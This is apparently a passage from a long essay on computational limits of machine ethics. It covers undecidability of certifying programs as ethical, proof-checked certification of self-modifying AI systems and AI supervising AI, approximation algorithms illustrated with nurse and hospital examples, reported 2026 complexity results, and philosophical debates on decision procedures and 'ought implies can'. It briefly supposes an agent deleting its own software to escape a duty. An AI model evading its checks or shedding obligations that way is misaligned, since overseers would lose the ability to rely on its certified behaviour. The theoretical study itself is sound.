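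A second theorem explains the pattern. A class of programs defined by behaviour is semi-decidable exactly when an algorithm can list finite records of behaviour such that a program belongs to the class if and only if it matches one of them. Once a program matches a record, nothing it does later can remove it from the class. The rule "Calls the nurse as soon as it is switched on" meets this condition, because a single run can show that the robot complies. Moral rules more often require that something never or always happen, and no finite record of behaviour can establish compliance with those.

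These results depend on requiring the rulebook to cover every compliant program in a general-purpose language with no time limit. An examiner can still certify any number of particular programs, including ones that obey a "never" rule, by proving that their code complies.

### Systems that change themselves

If an AI system rewrites its own code, a certificate for one version may not hold for the next. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that generality and lasting certification conflict. He represents self-modification as a computable rule that turns each program into its successor, and programs that behave alike must have successors that behave alike. The rule must also make at least one safe program unsafe. The program that never returns an answer must count as unsafe, and so must its successor.

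Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change preserves its status, that is, whether the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem, because preserving status is a property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others don't.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even when a program is known to be safe now, no algorithm can tell whether it will still be safe after the next change. He infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. But the first conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, as one of his examples shows. In it, "safe" means giving an answer to every question, and the change makes a program answer question 0 and run forever on all the others. The change therefore makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts this for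 safe programs is always right. The undecidable question in the example is whether a program is safe to begin with.

The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose the change replaces every answer "yes" with an endless loop. A safe program then stays safe if and only if it never answers "yes". No algorithm can decide this for every safe program, because a program could answer question *n* with "yes" if some other program has stopped within *n* steps and with "no" otherwise.

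The argument must therefore assume that the system may change itself by a rule that nobody designed to be checkable. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem doesn't apply to a system restricted to a small set of permitted changes, but he regards such a system as not fully general. A less drastic restriction would let a system adopt a new version only after checking a proof that the new version is safe and will apply the same test to its own successors. If the first version is safe and the proofs are reliable, every later version is safe too, however much its behaviour changes. However, the system must reject improvements that it can't prove safe.

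He also argues that one AI can't solve the problem by supervising another, because a supervisor powerful enough to do so would itself need supervision. This is a difficulty if the supervisor has to work out on its own what the other system will do. But checking a proof is much simpler, and a short, fixed program can check proofs that a far more capable machine has written.

Gumbau Mezquita argues against Melo and colleagues that checking one finite machine doesn't show that the same design is safe on all finite machines. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the first-order statements that are true in every finite structure. The objection is sound against anyone who promises a general method for all hardware, but a hospital needs to know only whether the machines it will use are safe.

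### Writing down what "ethical" means

Every theorem in this section assumes an exact division of programs into good and bad. Alfonseca and colleagues represent harm by a single instruction, HarmHumans(). *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* uses a forbidden operation, which the paper acknowledges is not a model of harm. Melo and colleagues leave all ethical judgments to the function *J* and say that defining *J* is the main difficulty in practice.

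Deciding whether a program is ethical is difficult partly because the same action can be right or wrong depending on the circumstances. Giving a patient penicillin may save his life, or kill him if he is allergic to it. The examiner therefore has to consider the robot together with its surroundings, and any proof will rely on a model of those surroundings. If the model leaves out allergies, even a valid proof that the robot never harms a patient does not cover allergic patients.

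Moral words are also hard to translate. A designer might define lying as making a statement that the robot's records show to be false. A robot that never lied in this sense could still tell Frank that his daughter had phoned, without mentioning that she was cancelling her visit. Banning misleading omissions would require a definition of "misleading", which depends on what Frank will infer and what he would want to know. The rules that are easiest to enforce exactly, such as a limit on tablets, tend to avoid such words, so they cover only a small part of what people expect from an ethical carer.

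People also disagree about what is ethical. One hospital may allow a robot to deceive a patient with dementia to spare him distress, while another forbids it. The same program could then be proved ethical by the first hospital's definition and unethical by the second's.

Better verification wouldn't settle which definition of "ethical" to use. A proof can establish that a program meets a definition, but proving that the definition captures what "ethical" means would require already having an exact statement of that meaning. People can instead compare its results with their own judgements about particular cases and revise one or the other when they conflict, much as philosophers test moral theories.

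## What approximate answers can guarantee

Most of the limits so far concern exact answers, so a machine might avoid them by computing an approximate answer instead. For some problems, a fast method provably gets within 1% of the best answer. For others, no fast method can guarantee anything useful unless P equals NP.

A nurse has ten hours of care to give. Patient A needs six hours and would gain 30 units of benefit. Patients B and C each need five hours and would gain 24. Nobody gains anything from an unfinished treatment. A natural rule is to start with whoever gains most per hour. A gains 5 per hour and the others 4.8, so the nurse treats A and then has too little time left to treat B or C. The total benefit is 30, but treating B and C would have produced 48.

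The rule can do far worse than that. Suppose one patient needs six minutes for a benefit of 1 and another needs all ten hours for a benefit of 90. The first gains slightly more per hour, so the nurse treats the first, no longer has time for the second, and achieves a benefit of 1 instead of 90.

### Guarantees for the nurse

A small change gives the rule an approximation guarantee, a proof that its answer is always within a stated distance of the best one. The nurse compares the benefit of following the rule with the benefit of treating only the patient who would gain most, and does whichever is better. If no single treatment takes more than ten hours, this always achieves at least half of the greatest possible benefit.

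1. List the patients by benefit per hour and go down the list until one doesn't fit. Call the benefit so far *G* and the benefit of the patient who doesn't fit *b*.
2. If the nurse could treat part of that patient for part of the benefit, she would fill all ten hours at the best available rates. No real selection can beat that total.
3. That total is at most *G* + *b*, so the best selection is worth at most *G* + *b*.
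4. Either *G* or *b* is therefore at least half of the best. The rule achieves at least *G*, and the single best patient gains at least *b*.

In the example, the nurse still treats A. She can calculate that no selection could achieve a benefit of more than 30 + 4 × 4.8 = 49.2, so she knows that her choice achieves at least 61% of the best possible benefit, even without knowing what the best is. The general guarantee can't be higher than a half. If A needed 5.1 hours for a benefit of 24.6, the rule would still choose A, and 24.6 is only 51% of 48.

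A machine can do much better than this. In 1975 Oscar Ibarra and Chul Kim published a method that can get as close to the best total as desired. It rounds each patient's benefit down to a multiple of a small unit, then fills in a table of the fewest hours needed for each possible total. With *n* patients and a permitted error of ε, the unit is ε/*n* times the largest benefit. Rounding removes less than one unit per patient, so the whole selection loses less than ε times the largest benefit, which is at most ε times the best total. Filling in the table takes about *n*³/ε steps. For a hundred patients and an error of 1%, that is 100 million steps, which take a tenth of a second at a billion steps a second. The NP-hardness of the exact problem hardly matters here, since nobody can measure the benefit of medical care to within 1%.

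### When even a rough answer is hard

Other problems allow only weaker guarantees. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 rules, some pairs of which contradict each other, and wants to repeal as few as possible to remove the contradictions. It can pick any contradictory pair, repeal both rules, and repeat until no contradictions are left. Any solution must repeal at least one rule from each of these pairs, so this method repeals at most twice as many as necessary. If ten repeals would have been enough, the hospital repeals at most twenty and keeps at least 980 rules.

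But if the minimum is 500, the same method may repeal all 1,000 rules. That is still within twice the minimum, but it leaves the hospital with no rules when it could have kept 500. Keeping as many compatible rules as possible is the same problem as the flood coordinator's search for the largest set of actions with no clashes. David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that approximating the size of the largest set is NP-hard even within a factor of *n*⁰·⁹⁹ for *n* rules. Keeping a single rule is already within a factor of *n*, so a fast method can guarantee little more than that unless P equals NP.

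Estimating probabilities can be just as hard. A machine can estimate how common a disease is by simulating 10,000 patients and counting the cases. The estimate will usually be within one percentage point, however many variables the simulation contains. But a doctor wants to know the probability of the disease given this patient's symptoms. If only one person in a billion has that combination of symptoms, the machine has to simulate about a billion patients to find one that matches.

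Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, unless P equals NP, no method avoids this difficulty in general for Bayesian networks like the one for the runaway trolley. Always estimating a probability as ½ gives an error of at most ½, and they showed that guaranteeing any smaller error is NP-hard, because estimates that accurate could be used to solve 3-SAT puzzles.

1. Build a network with a fair coin toss for each of the puzzle's variables, and a final variable that is true exactly when all the puzzle's conditions hold.
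2. Ask for the probability that the first coin came up "true", given that the final variable is true.
3. If the estimate is ½ or more, the real probability is above zero, so some solution makes the first variable true. If the estimate is lower, the real probability is below one, so some solution makes it false. Fix the first variable accordingly.
4. Do the same for each remaining variable. If the puzzle has a solution, this finds one.

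The proof uses extremely improbable evidence and variables whose values are completely determined by others. In 1997 Dagum and Luby gave a fast randomised method for networks with few observations and no probabilities close to zero.

The kindergarten with too few babysitters is an example of the restless bandit problem, named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that keep changing while nobody plays them. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that even telling whether the best achievable score is zero or positive is PSPACE-hard. Approximating the best score to within any factor is therefore also PSPACE-hard, because the estimate would be zero exactly when the best score is zero.

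Here too, a narrower problem has a guarantee. Suppose a social worker's families each switch at random between two conditions, and a visit helps in only one of them. She learns a family's condition only by visiting. In 2010 Sudipto Guha, Kamesh Munagala and Peng Shi gave a simple policy for problems of this form that is guaranteed to achieve nearly half of the best possible long-run average benefit.

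Stenseke is therefore right that suboptimal approximations are often intractable too. But NP-hard problems vary greatly in how well they can be approximated, and knowing that a problem is NP-hard isn't enough to tell whether it resembles the nurse's or the babysitters'.

### Small parameters and ordinary inputs

Besides approximating, one can cope with an NP-hard problem by finding an exact algorithm whose running time grows very quickly only with some quantity *k* that stays small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in *k* if an algorithm solves it in *f*(*k*) × *n*ᶜ steps, where *n* is the size of the input, *c* is a constant, and *f* can grow arbitrarily fast.

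Repealing contradictory rules is such a problem, with the number of repeals as *k*. Suppose the hospital will accept up to ten. A program takes any contradictory pair and tries repealing one rule and, separately, repealing the other. In each case it looks for another contradictory pair and does the same, abandoning any sequence that would need an eleventh repeal. There are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete sequences, and searching for contradictions takes about a billion checks, or one second. Trying every set of ten rules would mean testing about 260 billion trillion sets. With a limit of forty repeals, though, the program could take 35 years.

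Exact inference in Bayesian networks works the same way, with treewidth as the parameter. To use such results in ethics, someone has to show that the parameter is small in the cases that matter. A hospital's rulebook plausibly contains few contradictions, since people have been using it, but it is less clear that the networks linking people's choices in a city have low treewidth.

Typical inputs may also be easier than the worst ones. In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque tested a program on random 3-SAT puzzles and found that it needed the most steps at about 4.3 conditions per variable. Puzzles with far fewer or far more conditions were much easier.

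The nurse's problem has a stronger result. A program can build up selections one patient at a time and discard any selection if another gives at least as much benefit in no more hours. In the worst case, it discards nothing and ends up with 2ⁿ selections for n patients. But René Beier and Berthold Vöcking proved in 2003 that if the benefits are random, the average number of surviving selections is at most polynomial in n, even if an adversary chooses the hours. Real benefits aren't simply random, but random errors in estimating them make the worst cases unlikely.

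Restricting the inputs can remove the difficulty. If every patient needs the same number of hours, the nurse only has to treat those who would gain most. Average-case results, however, do not apply when people deliberately choose hard inputs, as criminals do when they encrypt hospitals' records.

### What changed in 2026

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removed the main support for the idea that NP-hard problems need exponential time. *CSE 599I Course Notes* (Beame, 2024) had called this a reasonable conjecture, because fifty years of work had barely improved on exhaustive search in the worst case. Anthropic reports that an internal model found the core of the refutation's algorithm with no human input. The algorithm also counts a puzzle's solutions, the kind of task that makes exact Bayesian inference hard. A month later there was already a simpler refutation, as John D.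 Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow sets out the consequences in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Many theorems had the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem takes at least so long". One of them implied that trying every group is essentially the best way to find *k* mutual friends in a network of *n* people. Such theorems no longer give any reason to believe their conclusions, but the conclusions may still be true.

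Fortnow also points out that the new algorithm doesn't help with every problem in NP. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of *n* cities, the best known method still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. Translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. One simple translation uses a variable for each pairing of a city with a position in the tour, so a hundred cities need 10,000 variables. A running time slightly better than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is no improvement on 2¹⁰⁰. The algorithm also doesn't help with finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total, a problem closely related to the nurse's.

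P versus NP remains open. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes he had written two years earlier on why people believe such conjectures. One reason for believing P ≠ NP was that many people had looked for fast algorithms and failed. He was more convinced by a second reason, that a fast algorithm for just one problem, satisfiability, would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. He noted that there was no comparable reason to believe that 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, needs about *n*² steps. That conjecture was also disproved in October. Decades of failing to find a fast algorithm now look like weaker evidence that none exists, but Gasarch's second reason still holds.

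Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI proved in November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers had long seen as a warm-up for it. The result means that no formula-like circuit of polynomial size, built from additions and multiplications, can calculate a quantity called the permanent. This doesn't settle P versus NP, and Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he expects no proof in his lifetime. He adds that the answer might matter less in practice than people assume, because P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and if they differ, existing programs might still work well on the problems people care about.

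The Unique Games Conjecture matters more for anyone who hopes to approximate. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), the conjecture is that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable. OpenAI released an AI model's proof of it in October.

The constraints are like those a manager might face when assigning shifts to volunteers. Each constraint links two volunteers and matches up their shifts, so that whichever shift Anna takes, exactly one shift for Ben satisfies it. If all the constraints can hold together, the manager can easily find a solution by trying each possible shift for Anna, which determines Ben's shift, then the shifts of everyone linked to Ben, and so on. But if only 99% of the constraints can hold together, this chain of deductions may soon go wrong. The theorem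 implies that, with enough different shifts, it is NP-hard to tell such cases from those in which no assignment satisfies even 1% of them.

Suppose a care home wants to divide its residents between two dining rooms so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible are separated. This problem is known as Max Cut. Tossing a coin for each resident separates half the quarrelling pairs on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a method that guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number. It represents residents as points on a high-dimensional sphere, places quarrelling residents as far apart as it can, and cuts the sphere in half at random. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing more than about 94.1% is NP-hard, but nobody knew whether guarantees between these two figures were possible. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, guaranteeing even 87.9% is NP-hard.

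According to Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, the conjecture also makes it NP-hard to do even slightly better than one of the main approximation techniques on a whole range of other problems. The OpenAI paper also proves this for Max Cut and for constraint problems in general, without using the conjecture. The hospital's method of repealing both rules in each contradictory pair guarantees a factor of two. Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and Oded Regev showed that the conjecture makes any better guarantee, such as 1.99, NP-hard.

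The table shows how these results affect the arguments about ethics.

| Argument | What it depends on | After the 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
| An agent must ask about every plan if plans can have any value | A count of questions | Unchanged |
| Finding the best plan is NP-hard when some actions clash | P ≠ NP | Still intractable if P ≠ NP, but this no longer suggests exponential time |
| Planning with partial signals is PSPACE-complete | P ≠ PSPACE | Unchanged |
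| Some logics of action are EXPTIME-complete | A proof that needs no unproved assumption | Unchanged |
| No algorithm can classify every program as ethical or unethical | The halting problem | Unchanged |
| A machine can settle for a good approximation | A fast method with a good guarantee | Weaker for problems such as Max Cut |

Stenseke says that problems with no polynomial-time algorithm take exponential time or longer. If P differs from NP, 3-SAT is now a counterexample. This mistake doesn't affect his argument against perfect moral machines, which needs only the absence of polynomial-time algorithms. Szeider showed that the refutation also changes nothing for working machines.

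All these guarantees concern the worst case. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every possible pattern of quarrels, so a program may still separate 99% of the quarrelling pairs in every real care home.

### Nearly the best

An act can be nearly as good as the best one, but the percentage depends on what we count. Suppose a flood threatens 1,000 people. Under the best plan 10 would die, and a fast method finds a plan under which 20 would die. The second plan achieves 99% of the best result if we count survivors, but it is twice as bad if we count deaths. If 900 people would have survived without any help, the best plan saves 90 lives and the other saves 80, which is 89% of the best. A guarantee of "99% of the best" therefore means little unless we specify what counts as zero.

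A guarantee about the total also leaves open who benefits. The nurse who treats A achieves 62.5% of the best possible total but helps none of the patients the best plan would have helped. Even plans whose totals are within 1% of each other can help entirely different patients. A consequentialist who cares only about the total can accept this, but someone who thinks B has his own claim to care will not think an algorithm's speed is a good enough reason to leave him out.

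### Nearly permitted

Prohibitions are harder to approximate. A surgeon who operates on a hundred patients and gets consent from only ninety-nine has wronged the other patient, and his conduct is not 99% permissible. Similarly, a plan that achieves its goal by killing only one person still violates a rule against killing anybody.

Some duties come in degrees. Someone who promised to arrive at noon and arrives at two minutes past has nearly kept the promise, and a factory that exceeds a noise limit by 1% has done less wrong than one that doubles it. In such cases, a method that slightly exceeds a limit may be acceptable, provided that the harm also grows gradually. This condition fails for a drug that becomes lethal just above its maximum dose.

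A machine can also approximate by being probably right about whether an act is permitted. Even if it classifies 99% of acts correctly, some of its errors may be serious violations. It can avoid these by refusing to act whenever it is unsure, as a cautious examiner rejects programs she can't verify. But this works only where doing nothing is permitted, so it doesn't help when the machine has a duty to rescue someone.

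It is often better to apply the prohibitions exactly and approximate only the benefit. The nurse can first remove from her list everyone who has refused treatment, then apply her improved rule to the rest. She never treats anyone without consent, and she still achieves at least half of the greatest benefit the prohibition allows.

This is easy because consent concerns one patient at a time. Prohibitions that link several choices can make it hard to find any permitted plan. Suppose the care home must assign residents to three wards, and certain pairs must never share one because they have attacked each other. Deciding whether a permitted assignment exists is NP-complete. Assigning everyone at random separates two-thirds of those pairs on average, which would be a decent start if separation were only desirable but is a failure if sharing a ward is forbidden. Opening a fourth ward might help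 the home more than looking for a better algorithm.

### How good is good enough

Even when near-optimal benefit is a sensible aim, someone has to decide how near is near enough. Stenseke considers the idea that an act is permissible if it comes close enough to a moral optimum, and objects that each such threshold needs its own justification. He accepts that people may be able to justify one in a particular context. That justification can't come from mathematics. The nurse's rule guarantees half the optimal benefit because of how the proof works, not because half has any special moral significance.

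A consequentialist can justify an approximate answer partly by the time it would take to find a better one. When the nurse has found a plan worth 30 and knows that none is worth more than 49.2, she could gain at most 19.2 by looking further. An hour of care is worth about 4.8, so she should certainly not give up more than four hours of it to keep looking. How far below four hours she should stop depends on how likely she is to find a better plan, which she can only estimate. Her reason to stop rests on the same values as her choice between patients, so she needs no separate standard of "good enough". The same reasoning explains why she may not treat A once a colleague has pointed out that B and C fit into ten hours, since she can now adopt the better plan without searching for it.

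That reasoning doesn't carry over to prohibitions. Suppose a drone's software estimates a 99% chance that a building contains no civilians, and another hour of watching could raise that figure. People who think civilians' lives may be weighed against military gains can compare the benefits and drawbacks of waiting. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to trade off lives in this way must still say how high the probability has to be, since certainty is impossible, but can't set that threshold by adding up benefits.

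## Whether a moral standard must be usable by the agent

Theorems about computation don't show that an ethical theory is flawed without a further premise, which writers on machine ethics seldom state. Applied to act consequentialism, the argument is as follows.

1. Act consequentialism requires the act with the best consequences.
2. No agent can always compute which act that is.
3. A moral theory is defective if no agent can always compute what it requires.
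4. Therefore act consequentialism is defective.

The third step is a claim about what moral theories are for, so no theorem could prove it. It is also too strong as stated. Medicine aims to cure patients with the least harm, and nobody thinks this aim is mistaken just because doctors cannot always work out how to achieve it.

### Standards and decision procedures

In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill answered critics who said that there is no time before acting to calculate the effects on general happiness. He replied that one might as well say nobody can live by Christianity because nobody can read through the Bible before every act. People have had the whole of history, he argued, to learn how murder and theft affect happiness. Sailors likewise depend on astronomy but can't wait to calculate the positions of the moon and stars, so they carry the Nautical Almanack,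 which lists positions calculated in advance. Mill thought that people need "secondary principles", such as rules against lying, and should appeal to happiness directly only when these principles conflict.

Mill's comparison with the nautical almanac makes ethics look a little easier than it is. One almanac serves every ship because the moon is in the same place for all of them, whereas a complete table of moral situations would be impossibly long. Mill also has agents consult the first principle when the rules conflict, and those cases probably take the most calculation.

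Henry Sidgwick made a related point about motives in *Methods of Ethics* (1874). He held that people should always obey the dictates of reason, but that this doesn't require them to act from consciously moral motives as often as possible. A parent who plays with a child out of affection may do more good than one who does it out of duty.

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, generalized these replies into a distinction between a standard of rightness, which specifies what makes acts right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. Critics had shown, at most, that estimating and comparing the consequences of every option is a bad decision procedure, and act utilitarianism as usually stated doesn't include that procedure. In a Polish version of the article, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), Bales describes somebody in a burning building who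 stops to calculate whether a jump from the first floor would be fatal. He would burn to death, but nobody would conclude from this that Newton's laws are useless.

The philosopher R. M. Hare developed the distinction into a two-level account of moral thinking, most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles learned through upbringing and experience. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and to settle conflicts between them. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge, unlimited powers of thought and no human weaknesses, who would need only the critical level. Everyone else needs both, and has to judge when to move from one to the other. On this view, the intractability results show that nobody has the archangel's powers of thought, which utilitarians already knew.

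How far the everyday procedure should depart from the standard is a practical question. Hooker argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists should recommend a procedure dominated by rules. Rules save time, and they make it harder for people to exaggerate the benefits of what they already want to do. They also let others predict what we will do, which matters to anyone who relies on our promises.

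### Standards that never guide anyone

Bales's distinction can seem too convenient, because it would protect almost any theory. For example, it would protect the theory that right acts are those listed in a book at the bottom of the sea, which nobody will ever read. Because nobody can get advice from that theory, it can't be faulted for wrong advice. But we want a moral theory partly to help us decide what to do, and a theory that never helps anyone doesn't serve that purpose. J. J. C. Smart, a leading act utilitarian, agreed with the critics about this. Bales quotes him as saying that the utilitarian criterion is meant to help people choose between the things they could do.

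Another objection, from Silva's *Debunking Objective Consequentialism*, starts from the common-sense view that people know, or at least have justified beliefs about, whether the acts they are considering are right. For example, you know that it would be wrong to push a stranger under a train. If rightness depends on consequences stretching over centuries, it is hard to see how you could know this.

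Bales accepts that a theory should help, but doubts that it has to help so directly. With a true standard, we would know what to look for, and we could judge rules of thumb and laws by whether accepting them leads to more right acts.

This is a better answer to intractability than to ignorance. The nurse with ten hours of care to give may be unable to find the best selection of patients from a long list, but she can easily see that treating B and C does more good than treating A. So she can use her standard to compare two plans even if she can't find the best one. Such comparisons are still easy in most problems of choosing a plan that have been proved NP-hard. If she couldn't compare even two plans, as in the cluelessness objection about long-run effects, the standard would be much closer to the book at the bottom of the sea. Computation can cause this problem too, since working out how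 good a single plan is may take too long in a densely connected Bayesian network.

A more plausible version of the third step is therefore that a theory is defective as a guide to the extent that agents can't use it even to compare realistic options. Few of the intractability theorems show that any ethical theory has this defect.

### What the designer has to supply

A philosopher can defend a moral standard and leave the choice of procedure to others, but someone building a care robot has to choose a procedure, because the robot can't act without a program.

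Bales's distinction still helps a designer who accepts consequentialism in one way, because she doesn't have to make the robot calculate consequences. She can install whichever program leads to the best results, even if it consists entirely of rules. To choose between two programs, she could simulate 10,000 nights on a ward with each and score every night from 0 to 100. Each program's average score would be accurate to within about one point, with 95% confidence, but nobody could say what the best possible program would have scored. The comparison is also only as good as the simulation and the scoring, and 10,000 ordinary nights may not include rare events such as a fire.

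She also has to consider what happens when many copies of her program are running. Bales discusses an example from the philosopher Richard Brandt, about a Frenchman living in wartime England. The government has asked everyone to save gas and electricity by heating their homes to no more than 50°F (10°C). The Frenchman expects nearly everyone to comply, so he reasons that heating his room to 70°F (21°C) won't harm the war effort and will make him much more comfortable. If everybody reasoned like this, the war would be lost. Bales replies that this counts against the Frenchman's procedure and not against the standard, because turning up the heating would no longer be harmless if everyone did it.

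The example is less contrived for a robot manufacturer than it may seem for one person. A manufacturer that sells a million robots installs the same reasoning in all of them, so it has to evaluate what happens when they all run the program it chooses. It can't choose a program for one robot while treating the behaviour of the other 999,999 as fixed.

### A safe with an unknown combination

Another argument for the third step appeals to the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that an agent has a duty to do something only if the agent can do it. If "can" includes being able to work out what to do, an agent has no duty to perform the best act when finding it would take too much computation.

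Suppose a nurse is treating a poisoned patient. The antidote would cure him completely, but it is in a safe with a six-digit code that she doesn't know. A drug in the cupboard would save his life but damage his kidneys. She has time to try one code or give him the drug, but not both. She can enter any six-digit code, including the correct one, so she is able to perform the best act even though she can't identify it.

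An act is objectively right if it is best given all the facts, and subjectively right if it is best given what the agent believes or has evidence for. Sidgwick illustrates the difference with a fanatic who resolutely does what he believes is right, although his belief is plainly mistaken. Typing the correct code is objectively right, while giving the drug is subjectively right. The nurse knows that giving the drug isn't objectively right, because she knows that some code would work. But if she tried to do the objectively right thing, she would have to guess, and the patient would almost certainly die. "Try to perform the objectively right act" would therefore be a terrible instruction to give her, although the objective standard still explains why the drug is worth giving, since the drug brings her closer to the outcome that the standard ranks highest.

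In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* (1997), Howard-Snyder uses a chess analogy to argue that the theory is false. She can't beat Karpov, the former world champion, although nothing stops her from making the winning moves. Similarly, she argues, we can't produce the best consequences available to us, so it isn't true that we ought to.

One reply is that the theory requires a particular act, such as pressing 4, 0, 7, 7, 1 and 9, and the nurse can certainly do that. *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism: A Comment* (1999) says the theory's chief defence is to restrict it to acts that people can perform, but argues that "ought implies can" still causes trouble for the theory. Andrić (2016) examines the dispute in detail, and in a later chapter he argues that objective consequentialism is compatible with the principle. He finds that how well Howard-Snyder's argument works depends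 partly on what an ability is and on how knowing how to do something relates to knowing facts.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "can". The nurse can open the safe in the sense that her fingers are able to make the right movements, but not in the sense that she is able to open it whenever she chooses. The first sense is enough if we use "ought" only to rank the available acts, but the second is what matters when we decide whether to blame her.

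In a variant of the case, the safe's code is the smaller prime factor of a 617-digit number engraved on the door. The patient can wait the five minutes it takes to type the code, but no longer. The nurse now lacks only computing time, like the hospital whose records criminals had locked.

The usual account of subjective rightness, on which she ought to maximize expected value given her evidence, gives the wrong answer here. The number on the door is part of her evidence, and its factors follow from it by arithmetic. Under the laws of probability, anything that follows logically from the evidence has probability 1, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would be certain of the code. On this account, then, she ought to type it in. To reach the sensible verdict, that she ought to give the drug, we have to make rightness depend on what she can work out in time as well as on her evidence. Limited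 computation therefore requires a change to ethical theory that ignorance of the facts doesn't.

The change has odd results. A chess program on a phone could beat Karpov, so whether Howard-Snyder can beat him depends on whether she may use one. If duties depend on computing power, a robot may have duties that a human in the same situation lacks, and it would lose them if somebody deleted its software. An agent might even delete its own software to get out of a duty. We could answer that it had an earlier duty to keep the software, much as a surgeon has a duty to stay sober before an operation.

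A complexity theorem cannot remove a particular duty, because it covers an infinite family of choices, some of which are easy. A nurse with three patients, for example, has no excuse for failing to compare the seven possible selections.

### Satisficing and bounded optimality

In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, set out to describe how an agent with limited time and knowledge could choose sensibly. In his best-known proposal, satisficing, the agent sets a level that would be good enough, examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. The agent raises the level if good options are easy to find and lowers it if they are rare.

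In simple cases we can calculate where the level should be. Suppose the options are equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100, and examining each one costs *c*. The agent should stop at the level *a* where one more look is worth exactly what it costs:

(100 − *a*)²/200 = *c*.

If each look reduces the total value by 2, then *a* is 80. On average, the agent examines five options and chooses one worth 90, which leaves 80 after subtracting 10 for the search. If each look reduces the total by only 0.5, *a* rises to 90. A satisficer with the right level is therefore maximizing, once we account for what the search takes away. Simon argued that real agents rarely know the range of options well enough to calculate this level, so they have to adjust it as they search.

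This is satisficing as a decision procedure. Michael Slote and other philosophers have also proposed satisficing as a moral standard, on which a good enough act is right even if the agent knows of a better one. However, a reason to stop searching early is not a reason to ignore a better option the agent has already found.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, two computer scientists, proposed a more general account in 1995. An ideal agent would take the best action after every possible series of observations, but a real machine may have no program that does this in time. They therefore compare programs instead of actions. For a machine *M*, a set of environments *E* and a measure of success *U*, the bounded-optimal program is

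*l*ₒₚₜ = argmax *V*(Agent(*l*, *M*), *E*, *U*).

Here Agent(*l*, *M*) is the behaviour that results when *M* runs the program *l*, and *V* is the expected success of that behaviour in those environments. "Argmax" means the program with the highest *V* among all those that *M* can run.

The world keeps changing while the machine computes, so the formula already accounts for delay. An emergency robot, for example, might lose one point for every second it takes to decide. A simple rule takes 1 second and leads to a result worth 60 points, for a score of 59. A careful analysis takes 60 seconds and leads to a result worth 90, for a score of 30. The simple rule is better on this machine. On a machine four times as fast, the rule scores 59.75 and the analysis scores 75, so the analysis is better, even though the robot's values haven't changed.

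Bounded optimality satisfies "ought implies can" by construction, since it compares only programs that the machine can run. But a machine that already has a bad program can't choose to run a better one, so the obligation falls on its designer. Finding the best program may be harder for her than the task she is trying to spare the robot, since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs that are only 1,000 bits long, and she can't test them all. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser goal. A program is asymptotically bounded optimal if it does at least as well as any rival program on all sufficiently complex problems when it alone is given a machine that is faster by some fixed factor.

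The account also judges a program by its average success, but the program with the best average might do something terrible in a rare case. Anyone who believes in absolute prohibitions would first have to exclude such programs and then look for the best of those that remain.

### Deciding how long to deliberate

If thinking takes time that the agent could use for something else, thinking is an act with consequences. Bales describes the regress that this seems to cause. An agent who must choose between A and B could first calculate their consequences, but that is a third option, C, so she has to consider whether C is worthwhile. Considering that is a fourth option, D, and so on without end. Rules of thumb don't seem to help, because she must still decide in each case whether to follow the rule or calculate.

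The regress arises only if every act must be justified in advance by a calculation, which a standard of rightness doesn't require. If the best thing to do is to stop thinking and pull the child out of the pond, then doing so is right, even if no one has calculated that stopping was best. The agent needs a habit or rule that makes her stop deliberating, and it can be a good one without her checking it each time.

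Sometimes a designer can prove in advance that a stopping rule is good. Suppose a robot can either give a patient a standard painkiller, which is 10 points worse than the best treatment, or keep searching for the best treatment, losing 1 point for each minute the patient waits. It has no idea how long the search will take. If it searches for ten minutes and then gives the standard painkiller, it never loses more than twice as much as it would have lost if it had known how long the search would take.

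- If the search would succeed within ten minutes, the robot loses one point per minute of searching, and even with hindsight it couldn't have done better.
- If the search would take longer, the robot loses 10 points by waiting and 10 by using the standard painkiller. With hindsight it would have given the painkiller immediately and lost 10.

The proof needs no probabilities, and the robot doesn't have to repeat it at the bedside. But the proof does assume that somebody knows how much worse the painkiller is and how much each minute of pain matters.

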